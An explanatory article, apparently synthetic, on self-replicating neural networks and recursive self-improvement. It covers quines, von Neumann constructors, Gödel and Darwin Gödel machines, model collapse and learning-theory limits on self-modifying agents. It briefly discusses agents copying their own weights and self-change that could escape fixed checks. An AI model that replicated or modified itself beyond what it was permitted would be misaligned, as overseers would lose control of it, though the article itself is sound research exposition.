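# Self-replicating neural networks and AI that improves itself without retraining from scratch

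## What weights are, and what copying, changing and inheriting them mean

A self-replicating neural network outputs a copy of its own weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it does. Such networks are part of the wider subject of AI systems that change their weights or pass them on to a successor, and so might keep improving without anyone training a new system from scratch. When each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use AI for much of their coding and a growing share of their research, but people still do part of the work, and full recursive self-improvement remains hypothetical.

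### Weights, the forward pass and the gradient step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, which many authors also call parameters. It takes an input in numerical form, such as a picture or a text, multiplies the input numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and repeats these steps over many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two nodes in the network. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the weights.

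The smallest possible network has a single weight and computes y = wx. Suppose w is 2 and the input x is 1. The forward pass gives 2, but the right answer, the target, is 3. Training needs one number for how wrong the output is, called the loss, and a common choice is the squared error: (2 − 3)² = 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (y − 3) × x = −2, so raising w a little lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.1:

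w = 2 − 0.1 × (−2) = 2.2

The next forward pass gives 2.2, and the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.64. Another step takes w to 2.36. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 3, so with enough steps w gets as close to 3 as needed.

Larger networks do this for all their weights at once. Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of lecture notes, works through a network with four adjustable numbers that outputs −2 where the target is 0. One gradient step raises two of the numbers and lowers the other two, which changes the output to −0.935. Backpropagation, the method that finds all the gradients together, takes only a small multiple of the computation of one forward pass however many weights there are, which is why training billions of them is feasible.

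A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.69 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Such models train on 1 to 20 trillion tokens of text, according to Krishnamurthy (2026) in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. To write an answer, the trained model draws one token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

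Developers can save a model's weights to a file, called a checkpoint, at any time. A checkpoint of a small language model with 1.5 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 3 gigabytes.

### Why a released model stays frozen

After training, the developer normally fixes the weights, and users can only run forward passes. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), work mostly done at Google, describes language models as "largely static" after deployment. They adapt only through in-context learning, which is the use of text in their current input. A chatbot can use a person's name while it stays in that text, but the weights don't change to store it. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones.

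Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its documentation (*Model IDs and versioning*) that the weights behind a given model name never change and that an updated model gets a new name. Behaviour can still differ slightly because the software around the model changes.

One reason for freezing the weights is that a gradient step requires a target as well as the intermediate results of the forward pass, which a server that only answers questions can discard. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, measured the extra time and memory on a 1.5-billion-weight model by attaching an adapter, a small set of about a million extra weights, and updating only the adapter after each of six answers. Producing the answers took 32 seconds, and the gradient work took another 45. Peak memory while serving rose fivefold, from 3.04 to 16.06 GiB, which matters to a company whose servers answer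 many people at once. The test was small and handled one request at a time, and Derehag left open whether the updates taught the model anything useful.

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) think that computing time is a smaller problem than having to check a changed model again. Between release and retirement, a model collects benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so someone has to repeat the checks if the weights change. Anthropic's practice of giving every changed model a new name fits this account. Training a network on something new can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

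### Four ways to set or change weights

People say "training" for several operations that differ in where they start and where the new values come from.

| Operation | Starting weights | Source of the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random | Gradient steps over the whole body of training data |
| Continued training | Those of a trained network | Gradient steps over a further large body of data |
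| Fine-tuning | Those of a trained network | Gradient steps over a usually small, chosen body of data |
| Direct weight editing | Those of a trained network | Values written in, with no gradients and no training run |

Training from scratch, continued training and fine-tuning all use the same arithmetic, but only training from scratch starts from random weights. Continued training gradually becomes fine-tuning as the data become fewer and more specialised. Direct weight editing writes new values into the weights without training. In the one-weight network, 3 divided by 1 is 3, so we can write 3 into w. No such formula gives all the weights of a language model, but formulas do exist for limited edits. Liu and colleagues count these edits, along with fine-tuning and merging adapters, among the ordinary ways to put new knowledge into a released model.

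The starting point matters because building a leading system from scratch is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and largest training stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The same report describes developers using continual fine-tuning to keep large models current without repeating that stage. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, identifies reusing existing knowledge as the main saving over starting again.

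In the toy network, inheritance saves training steps because the inherited weight starts closer to the target. Suppose the target rises from 3 to 3.2. A network that has already reached w = 3 comes within 0.01 of the new target in 14 steps, while one that starts at a random value of −5 needs 31. But this example favors inheritance because the toy network's loss has a single lowest point, so training ends at the same weight from any start. A large network's loss has a more complicated shape, and old weights can be a poor place to start.

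### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Copying means producing the same weights somewhere else. When users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison reprinted, that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading one unchanging file. Copying does not make a model better, just as ten thousand copies of the network with w = 2 all output 2.

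Changing a model means giving some of its weights new values. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on radiological images has changed it. The change may make the model worse. A developer can make the change by running the training, or the system can make it by picking the data or writing the new values itself. The term "self-modification" fits only when the system makes the change, and many claims about self-improving AI depend on how much of the work the system did.

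Inheriting means that a new or altered network starts from the trained weights of an earlier one. For example, a developer might begin version two of a model from the last checkpoint of version one. A related technique, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The student picks up the teacher's behaviour, often with very little compute, but need not contain any of its weights.

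The last ability, becoming better at improving, is the hardest to demonstrate. In the toy network, the answers get better as w approaches 3, but the network doesn't get better at improving, because each step still closes exactly one fifth of the remaining gap. If something in the system raised the step size from 0.1 to 0.4, each step would close four fifths of the gap. The system would then improve faster because its training procedure had changed, without any direct change to w. A step size above 1, however, would make every step overshoot by more than the previous error, so the loss would grow. In a real AI system, the equivalent would be a model that finds a better training method, and a successor that uses this method and finds the next one sooner.

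A system could copy, change and inherit weights for years without getting any faster at improving, or without improving at all. So an experiment in which a network reproduces itself is no evidence of runaway progress. Conversely, an AI system might greatly speed up the design of its successors even if each one starts training from random weights instead of inherited ones.

### Where the copying machinery lies

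A checkpoint is a file, so any computer can copy it exactly. Anthropic states that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform that offers them. The network plays no part in this copying, so being copied does not make it a self-replicator.

A neural network quine is a network trained to output its own weights. Chang and Lipson (2018) built a small, approximate one in *Neural Network Quine*. The name comes from quines, computer programs that print their own code. The network is interesting because it does part of the copying itself, though the ordinary copy command is a far better way to duplicate a file. Chang and Lipson hoped that AI systems able to replicate and improve "without additional machinery" could get better through natural selection, as living things did.

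How much of the copying machinery moves into the network is open to dispute. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that network quines are hard to call true self-replicators because they still depend on outside mechanisms, both to train them and to put the predicted weights into a new network. Most practical cases fall between the copy command and the quine. For example, an AI agent, meaning a model that can use software tools, might issue the copy command itself. The computer would then do the copying, and the agent would need access, permissions and somewhere to run the copy.

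Exact copying also lets a developer reverse a bad change to a model's weights, provided it has kept the old checkpoint. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The developer of an open-weight model loses control over reversing changes, because anyone may download the files and nobody can recall the copies.

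### The question

Could an AI system keep improving indefinitely by building on its present weights? Each version would have to start from the weights of the one before, never from random values, and do better than that version on held-out problems, which are test problems kept separate from everything used to make each change.

A method that can update a model's weights many times may not be able to do so indefinitely. Liu and colleagues wrote successive batches of facts into the slack that rounding leaves around each stored weight, so that the released file could always be recovered. They found that this slack runs out. They estimated that a model with 1.7 billion weights could take in a total of at most 2.3 to 3.4 times the first batch, unless the operator rounded the weights again and issued a new file. Even with such renewals, a model with 8 billion weights learned the sixth batch only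 about half as well as the first. Other methods may have more room. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that models that learn in their weights after release may be closer than most people expect, and warns that some research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals assumes frozen weights.

The evidence on this question is of several kinds, each with its own limits. A proof can establish that unending improvement is possible or impossible under stated assumptions, but not that any real system meets them. An experiment on a small network can show that a mechanism works and how it breaks down, but the result may not hold for a network a million times larger. A developers' report on one long project can show that a team carried weights through many changes, but it usually lacks a comparison run trained from scratch, which would show how much the inherited weights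 contributed. A company's statement can describe work on its strongest models that outsiders cannot see, but readers have to trust the company's choice of figures.

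## Proofs that a machine can copy itself or rewrite itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine keeps its description on a separate tape and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the new machine and once as data to copy for the new machine. This avoids a regress that seems to prevent a machine from storing a complete plan of itself, since the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on.

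### One description, two uses

The design has a constructor, which builds whatever machine a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates any tape symbol by symbol, and a controller, which runs the other two in order. The tape describes these three parts and nothing else. Reproduction then goes as follows:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet.
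2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. The controller gives the duplicate to the new machine and switches it on.

The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier supplies the new tape. Cells likewise use DNA both as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy, though biologists discovered this only after von Neumann's lectures.

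A quine, a program that prints its own code, uses the same trick. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text under the name s. This text is a template for the whole program, with a gap, written %r, where the text belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of s and prints the result. In the template, \n starts a new line and %% produces a single % sign. The program uses s as both the template and the text inserted into it, and the output is the same two lines.

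The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable task Q that takes a program's text and some further data as inputs, there is a program p that, given data y, computes Q(p, y). In other words, p carries out the task on its own text. If the task is to print the text, p is a quine. The task could also be to print an altered text. For example, a slightly longer program could begin with n = 0 and print itself with n raised by one. Every descendant would differ from its parent, but none would perform any task better. The theorem holds for every general-purpose programming language, so a program doesn't need to be especially sophisticated to process its own code.

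### An exact self-copier made of threshold units

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) implements von Neumann's design in a neural network. The network consists of threshold units, the model neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced in 1943. Each unit multiplies its inputs, each 0 or 1, by weights of −1, 0 or 1, then adds the results and a whole number called the bias. It outputs 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −2 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

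The construction has two levels of network, and only the inner one reproduces. The outer network has fixed weights. Its state, the pattern of 0s and 1s it carries from one step to the next, holds lists of records. Each record describes one unit of an inner network by giving its two weights, its bias, the two places it reads inputs from and the place it writes its output. At every step, the outer network looks up one record and computes that unit's output, so going through a whole list runs the inner network once. The outer network runs the inner one as the Python interpreter runs a quine. The inner network's weights are data in the outer network's state, so the inner network can write a new set of them.

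The smallest self-copier has 143 records, totaling 3,718 bits. They sit in one of several storage banks arranged in a ring, each with its own tape. The constructor clears the next bank and its tape, decodes its own 3,150-bit description into that bank, rewinds, copies the description onto that bank's tape and hands control to the copy. The copy then does the same to the bank after it. In a ring of three banks with 160 slots each, one generation took 1,191,183 steps, and Norton ran six generations. Once every bank holds a copy, new copies overwrite old ones and the state of the whole system repeats in a cycle.

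This constructor only builds and copies. Norton also built a general-purpose computer from 17,598 threshold units. It has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. Units with many inputs are split into several two-input records, so the stored version takes 36,080 records. With a 27-instruction program, the computer can build any network that fits in a bank, including itself. One generation takes about 96 billion steps of the outer network. Without an outer network, the computer produces only a file that describes itself, and outside software must turn that file back into a running network.

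The copies are exact because every total inside a unit is a whole number. A total of 0 gives an output of 1, and a total of −1 gives an output of 0. The cutoff is halfway between the two totals, so a disturbance smaller than 1/2 can't change any output, and errors that small don't build up over generations. By contrast, a trained network that outputs its weights approximately loses information with each generation.

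Using an odd number r of copies of every unit raises the margin from 1/2 to r/2. In Norton's simulations with random noise of standard deviation 0.10, the plain computer failed after writing 143 bytes of a 305,508-byte description. A version with three copies of every unit wrote the whole description even with a standard deviation of 0.25. The extra copies help less if units sometimes output the opposite of the right value regardless of their total. The guarantee then holds for this computer only if the chance of a flip is below about 0.07%.

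Norton proved these results, except for one lemma about the file format, in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. As Norton points out, the existence of self-copying networks already follows from the classical results of von Neumann and Kleene. The new contribution is a working construction with exact sizes and noise limits. But "the fixed network itself is not reproduced." Its state is too large to fit in its own working memory, so a network that also rebuilds the network running it would need a different construction.

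### The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

A machine that rewrites itself, rather than only copying itself, can improve. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine runs two routines side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem-solving method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole program, itself included. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, the cost of each operation, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest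 of its life. The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof, until it has proved a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of continuing with the present program

It then runs the rewrite. The right-hand side of the condition is the value of continuing with the present program, which includes continuing to search, so it already takes account of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, but the optimality is relative to the chosen axioms and utility function, and it assumes that the axioms do not contradict each other.

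Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is how long the search can take. The initial searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the computing time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is 10⁻²⁰, so the search can take on the order of 10²⁰ times as long as the program itself needs. The method still counts as optimal in the theoretical sense, which ignores such constant factors. The machine might switch to a faster searcher, but it must first use the initial one to find a proof that the switch is an improvement.

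Some improvements also cannot be proven to help. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to skip any rewrite whose benefit is real but unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much without a proof either. That reply is less convincing for engineering, where people adopt most improvements because they worked in a trial.

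The practical difficulty is stating the axioms for a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that receives a new testing tool. Whether this apparently useful tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the task, and a tool tuned for one setting may hinder the agent in another. Better theorem-proving software would not remove this difficulty, because nobody knows how to write down the axioms.

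Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, described the one serious attempt at an implementation in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He had written a system that could stop and inspect its own running code at about 50 million points per second, and he considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on a description, inside the program, of how the program runs. Proof software is usually designed to reason about something that doesn't change, but here the object of the proof included the proof software itself while it was running. He also mentioned a possible theoretical hurdle that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had set out that year.

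### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how a system that relies on proofs could approve a successor that also relies on proofs. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and let P be any statement in it. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. So T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

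Suppose a parent program that reasons in T is deciding whether to build a successor that also reasons in T and acts only when it has proved that the action is good. The parent can prove that the successor will have such a proof for every action it takes. To approve the successor, the parent must then infer "this action is good" from "T proves that this action is good". By Löb's theorem, T can prove that implication only for actions it can directly prove good. The parent would have to check every future action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. The problem arises even if the successor is a Gödel machine with only a slightly altered proof searcher.

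A simple way around the problem is to give the parent a stronger system, T plus an axiom stating that everything T proves is true. This parent can approve a successor that reasons in T but not one that reasons in the stronger system, so each generation has to be logically weaker than the one before. If the parent starts with a finite number of such axioms, they eventually run out.

Schmidhuber had earlier addressed a related worry, that a later rewrite might undo the good of the first. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if the proof covers all the later changes that follow from it. This is correct, but it leaves open whether such a proof can be found, which Löb's theorem puts in doubt. Without the proof, the machine would never make the rewrite, so it would do no harm.

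The obstacle also does not block every rewrite. If the successor is a fixed routine that makes no further decisions by proof, the parent can reason about its behaviour directly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, and a short proof shows that the machine should start pressing. In such a case the machine might delete its proof searcher, which would end its self-improvement.

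Another possible reply is to accept less than certainty. Schmidhuber suggested that a machine on error-prone hardware should work with statements that are probably true, which avoids some problems of consistency. That alone doesn't show that such a machine could approve a successor as strong as itself. Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start a Gödel machine and leave it to run unsupervised. He expected that people would have to test and correct the system as it grew, much as schools do with children.

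### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

Later researchers kept the idea of a machine that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement for a proof. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived. That is true only if "Gödel machine" is used loosely, because the best-known of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges each rewrite by test results rather than by proof.

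The system that Zhang and colleagues built starts with one coding agent. The agent consists of a language model with frozen weights and a body of Python code around it, which contains the prompts, the tools and the order of work. At first it has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chances, and having many working offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
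2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and up to 200 if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the search continue from an agent that scores lower than its parent. The best agent's lineage included two such drops, at rounds 4 and 56.

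The main run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The researchers used two benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix problems in existing software projects, and Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
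| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) swapped in | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The fall from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark suggests that part of the gain was specific to the 50 tasks used in the search, or came from luck in picking the top scorer. Most of the gain was real, though, since agents developed on one benchmark also did better on the other. Sensible engineering changes let the best agents view and edit part of a file instead of the whole, and make several attempts at a task before a model chose among them.

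The last row shows that the new code helped a model that had played no part in the search, so the improvement was in the code and didn't depend on one particular set of weights. The system changed and inherited code, while the weights stayed as Anthropic had released them.

The evidence on whether the system gets better at improving itself comes from a comparison run in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. The agents it produced improved early on, but their gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at modifying agents, which fits the design's assumption that editing an agent is itself a coding task. But the frozen model limits how far such gains can go, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

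Related systems change other parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than by how well the agent itself does the task. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. Gödel Agent modifies its own code while that code is running.

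In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written step turns test logs into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one fully editable program. Its gains on coding were comparable to those of the earlier system. In a more informative test, agents developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots had to produce graders for olympiad-level mathematics solutions. They were still effective at this new task, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that modifies agents.

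This is more direct evidence than the coding scores that the system got better at making improvements, because its skill at making modifications carried over to different tasks. However, the experiment ran for a limited number of rounds with frozen models and fixed tests. According to the paper, the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### What the existence proofs leave open

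Norton designed the self-copying networks rather than training them. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not whether gradient descent would find them. The trained networks Norton surveys reproduce their weights only approximately.

The proofs also leave open whether copies can get better. In Norton's ring, every copy is identical. In von Neumann's design, if someone alters the tape, the constructor builds the altered machine and the copier passes the alteration on. The offspring can be more complex than the parent, since the 143-record constructor builds any network that fits in a bank. But no part of the design checks whether an alteration is an improvement, and most random alterations would probably break the constructor.

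The Gödel machine does include such a check, but its theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine proves useful. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it never proves any rewrite useful. Passing a test is easier than finding a proof, but so far tests have guided changes to the code around a model rather than to its weights. Zhang and colleagues suggested extending the Darwin Gödel Machine to rewrite its own training script and so produce new weights, but left this for later because training a model takes so much computation.

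## Theoretical conditions for improvement that continues

A system that rewrites itself without proofs needs another way to choose its changes, and the method it uses affects how long it can keep improving. Theoretical work points to four requirements: a check that is better than the system's own guesses, information or computation it has not yet used, limits on self-change that leave it able to learn, and gains that do not shrink too fast.

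### A check better than the system's guesses

A language model can learn from its own answers only if something separates the good ones from the bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models do this for themselves. A model answers each question many times and then grades its own answers, and the researchers discard those with low grades. They define the generation-verification gap as:

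gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question, 40 right and 60 wrong, and its grading passes 32 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Then 32 of the 56 remaining answers are right, or 57%, so the gap is 17 points over the original 40%. If the grading passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the accuracy would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero. The relative gap is the gain divided by the room for improvement, here 17 out of 60 points, or 29%.

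Training the model on the remaining answers should then raise its accuracy by about the gap, minus any part of that gain the training fails to reproduce. This works only if the model's answers vary, because filtering identical answers changes nothing.

Song and colleagues tested several families of open models, with 128 answers per question. In mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all grading methods. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. The gap also depended on the type of task. A model with 72 billion weights answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was below 0.3 points, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering its answers nearly tripled that. Smaller models in its family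 had almost no gap on sudoku, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in.

The gap also closes quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models. The answers also became less varied, and the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. The researchers suspect that the grading rejects rare correct answers. Continuing past this point can make a model worse. In a 15-round self-training run in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and later declined.

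When one model graded a different model's answers and the grader stayed fixed, the gap shrank as the answering model got stronger, because its mistakes became harder to spot. So the checking has to improve along with the answers, or come from something other than the model. Combining three ways of grading helped somewhat, raising the 72-billion-weight model's gap in school mathematics from at most 2.5 points to 3.65.

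### Information and computation not yet used

Information theory offers a more general reason for a plateau. Let X stand for facts about the world, Z for a model's present weights, D for text the model writes, and Z′ for the weights after training on that text. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the facts. Since the text depends on the world only through the weights, a theorem called the data-processing inequality gives:

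I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; D) ≤ I(X; Z)

For example, suppose a model thinks there is a 60% probability that a certain bridge opened in 1932. It could write a thousand essays that mention 1932 and train on them until the probability reached 99%. This would make the model more confident, but no more likely to be right.

The result depends on the loop being closed, which *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) defines as receiving no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no signal from a fixed checker independent of the current model. The paper also describes a model that was trained to judge answers and had to infer its own grading criteria. Its judgements got worse even though the answers stayed the same, because nothing outside the model fixed the criteria.

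AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, seems to contradict the argument. It was given the rules of a game but no human games, and became better than any human player by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that classical information theory would credit it with learning little or nothing. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so in the classical sense they contain all of that information. But no computer could work out all those moves from them directly. AlphaZero used computation to turn some of what the rules imply into weights that quickly produce good moves.

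Finzi and colleagues define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity but not classical information, which still obeys the data-processing inequality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper sceptical of self-improvement in language models, agrees that extra computation can make existing information more accessible but can't add information beyond what the complete inputs contain.

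Self-play also has a reliable check, because the rules of the game determine who won regardless of the model's weights. Computer programs with thorough tests and proofs in a formal language come close to this. The opening date of a bridge does not, because reasoning can't establish it and someone has to look it up. This distinction fits the results on trivia and sudoku, although the smaller models' failure at sudoku shows that a particular model may be unable to check answers that are easy to check in principle.

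The information argument rules out learning new facts about the world in a closed loop, but it allows a system to get better at working out what it could already deduce. How long that can continue depends on the task, since a game has a best possible way to play but mathematics always has more theorems to prove. The philosopher's ideal of unlimited self-teaching appears in a paper by the AI researcher Tom Schaul. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, summarises his conditions for it as feedback that is informative and matches the real goal, experience that is broad enough, and enough capacity to store what the system learns.

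### Model collapse and the original data

A closed loop can also destroy information. In model collapse, models trained on the output of earlier models get progressively worse (Shumailov et al., 2024). *Grounded Scaling* (2026) summarises this finding as a loss of diversity when models train only on self-generated data.

Rare things can disappear through sampling alone. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes a thousand texts. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those texts would have no example of the bird, and later generations could not recover it. Other rare things would vanish in the same way, while common ones would take up a growing share.

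Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether the damage comes from using generated data or from discarding the original data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on everything collected so far. Error on test stories rose from generation to generation in every configuration when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

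Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers ran a version that replaced the old stories with an equally large set of generated ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly. The original data therefore helped in some way beyond adding more text.

They also proved a result for linear regression, where each generation fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to noisy data produced by the previous fit. Let c be the error of the first fit. After n generations, the error behaves as follows:

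- If each data set replaces the last, the error is n × c.
- If the data accumulate, the error is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × c, which never exceeds 1.65 × c.

In the second case, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data at generation n, so its noise has less and less influence. If the data set grows but contains only generated data, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

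The protection was weaker in an experiment on images of faces, where the error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Every generation in these experiments started from random weights, so the damage passed only through the data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop can arise when developers repeatedly fine-tune one model on its own output.

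Two later results on how much real data is enough seem to conflict, but they are compatible because one concerns collapse and the other concerns continued improvement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all the real data leads to collapse in a model based on bell curves, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can halt progress. A model whose error stays below a fixed limit has avoided collapse in Gerstgrasser's sense, but it may still fail to benefit from more data.

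Improvement therefore requires selecting the generated data as well as avoiding collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data worked much better than unchecked data and sometimes better than the full human-written set. However, *Grounded Scaling* argues that a model trained for long enough on answers approved by an imperfect checker ends up imitating the checker's preferences, including its mistakes.

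### Limits on self-change that preserve learning

A good check and fresh data may not help a system whose changes to itself leave it unable to learn from them. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, proves when this happens under the assumptions of classical learning theory.

Their main example is a learner that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. Points where the polynomial is above zero go into one class and the rest into the other. A polynomial of degree d can cross zero at most d times, and some polynomial of that degree fits any labelling of d + 1 points. So a learner that uses degree 9 can fit ten points perfectly even if their labels are random coin tosses, and a perfect fit is then no evidence that it will classify an eleventh point correctly. The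 VC dimension of a family of rules, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 here.

Suppose the learner can change itself by raising the degree whenever this increases its utility, which is its own measure of success. If the utility rewards a close fit to its existing data, each increase may look like progress. But if the degree has no upper limit, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee good results on new ones.

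The theorem concerns the collection of all prediction rules available to any version the system could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. The system can learn with a guarantee if and only if this collection has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, for any source of data, a known number of examples is enough to get close to the best rule in the collection with high probability. It isn't enough for each version to have a finite dimension, because the collection can still have an infinite one, as it does when the versions use degrees 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit.

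Wang, Dorchen and Jin also propose a rule that keeps a system on the safe side. It accepts a change only if two conditions hold:

1. The error on separate validation data falls by a chosen margin, plus twice the largest likely measurement error. The factor of two covers mistakes in measuring both the old and the new version.
2. The new version stays within a family of rules whose VC dimension has a limit set in advance.

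With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least the margin, so the changes must eventually stop. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the permitted family has an error of 10%, and the margin is one point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. To continue, it needs a larger family, and it needs more data to keep the guarantee meaningful. In this setting, safe improvement without end would require unlimited data.

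The assumptions are strong. The examples must be independent draws from one unchanging source, which excludes a system that learns from data it generates or chooses itself. The validation data must be separate, and the analysis covers changes to only one part of the system at a time. The proof that a system will drift beyond the limit assumes that the system can always find a change that adds capacity without worsening the fit, and that its utility directly rewards added capacity. Few real systems have such a reward, but those without one could still drift.

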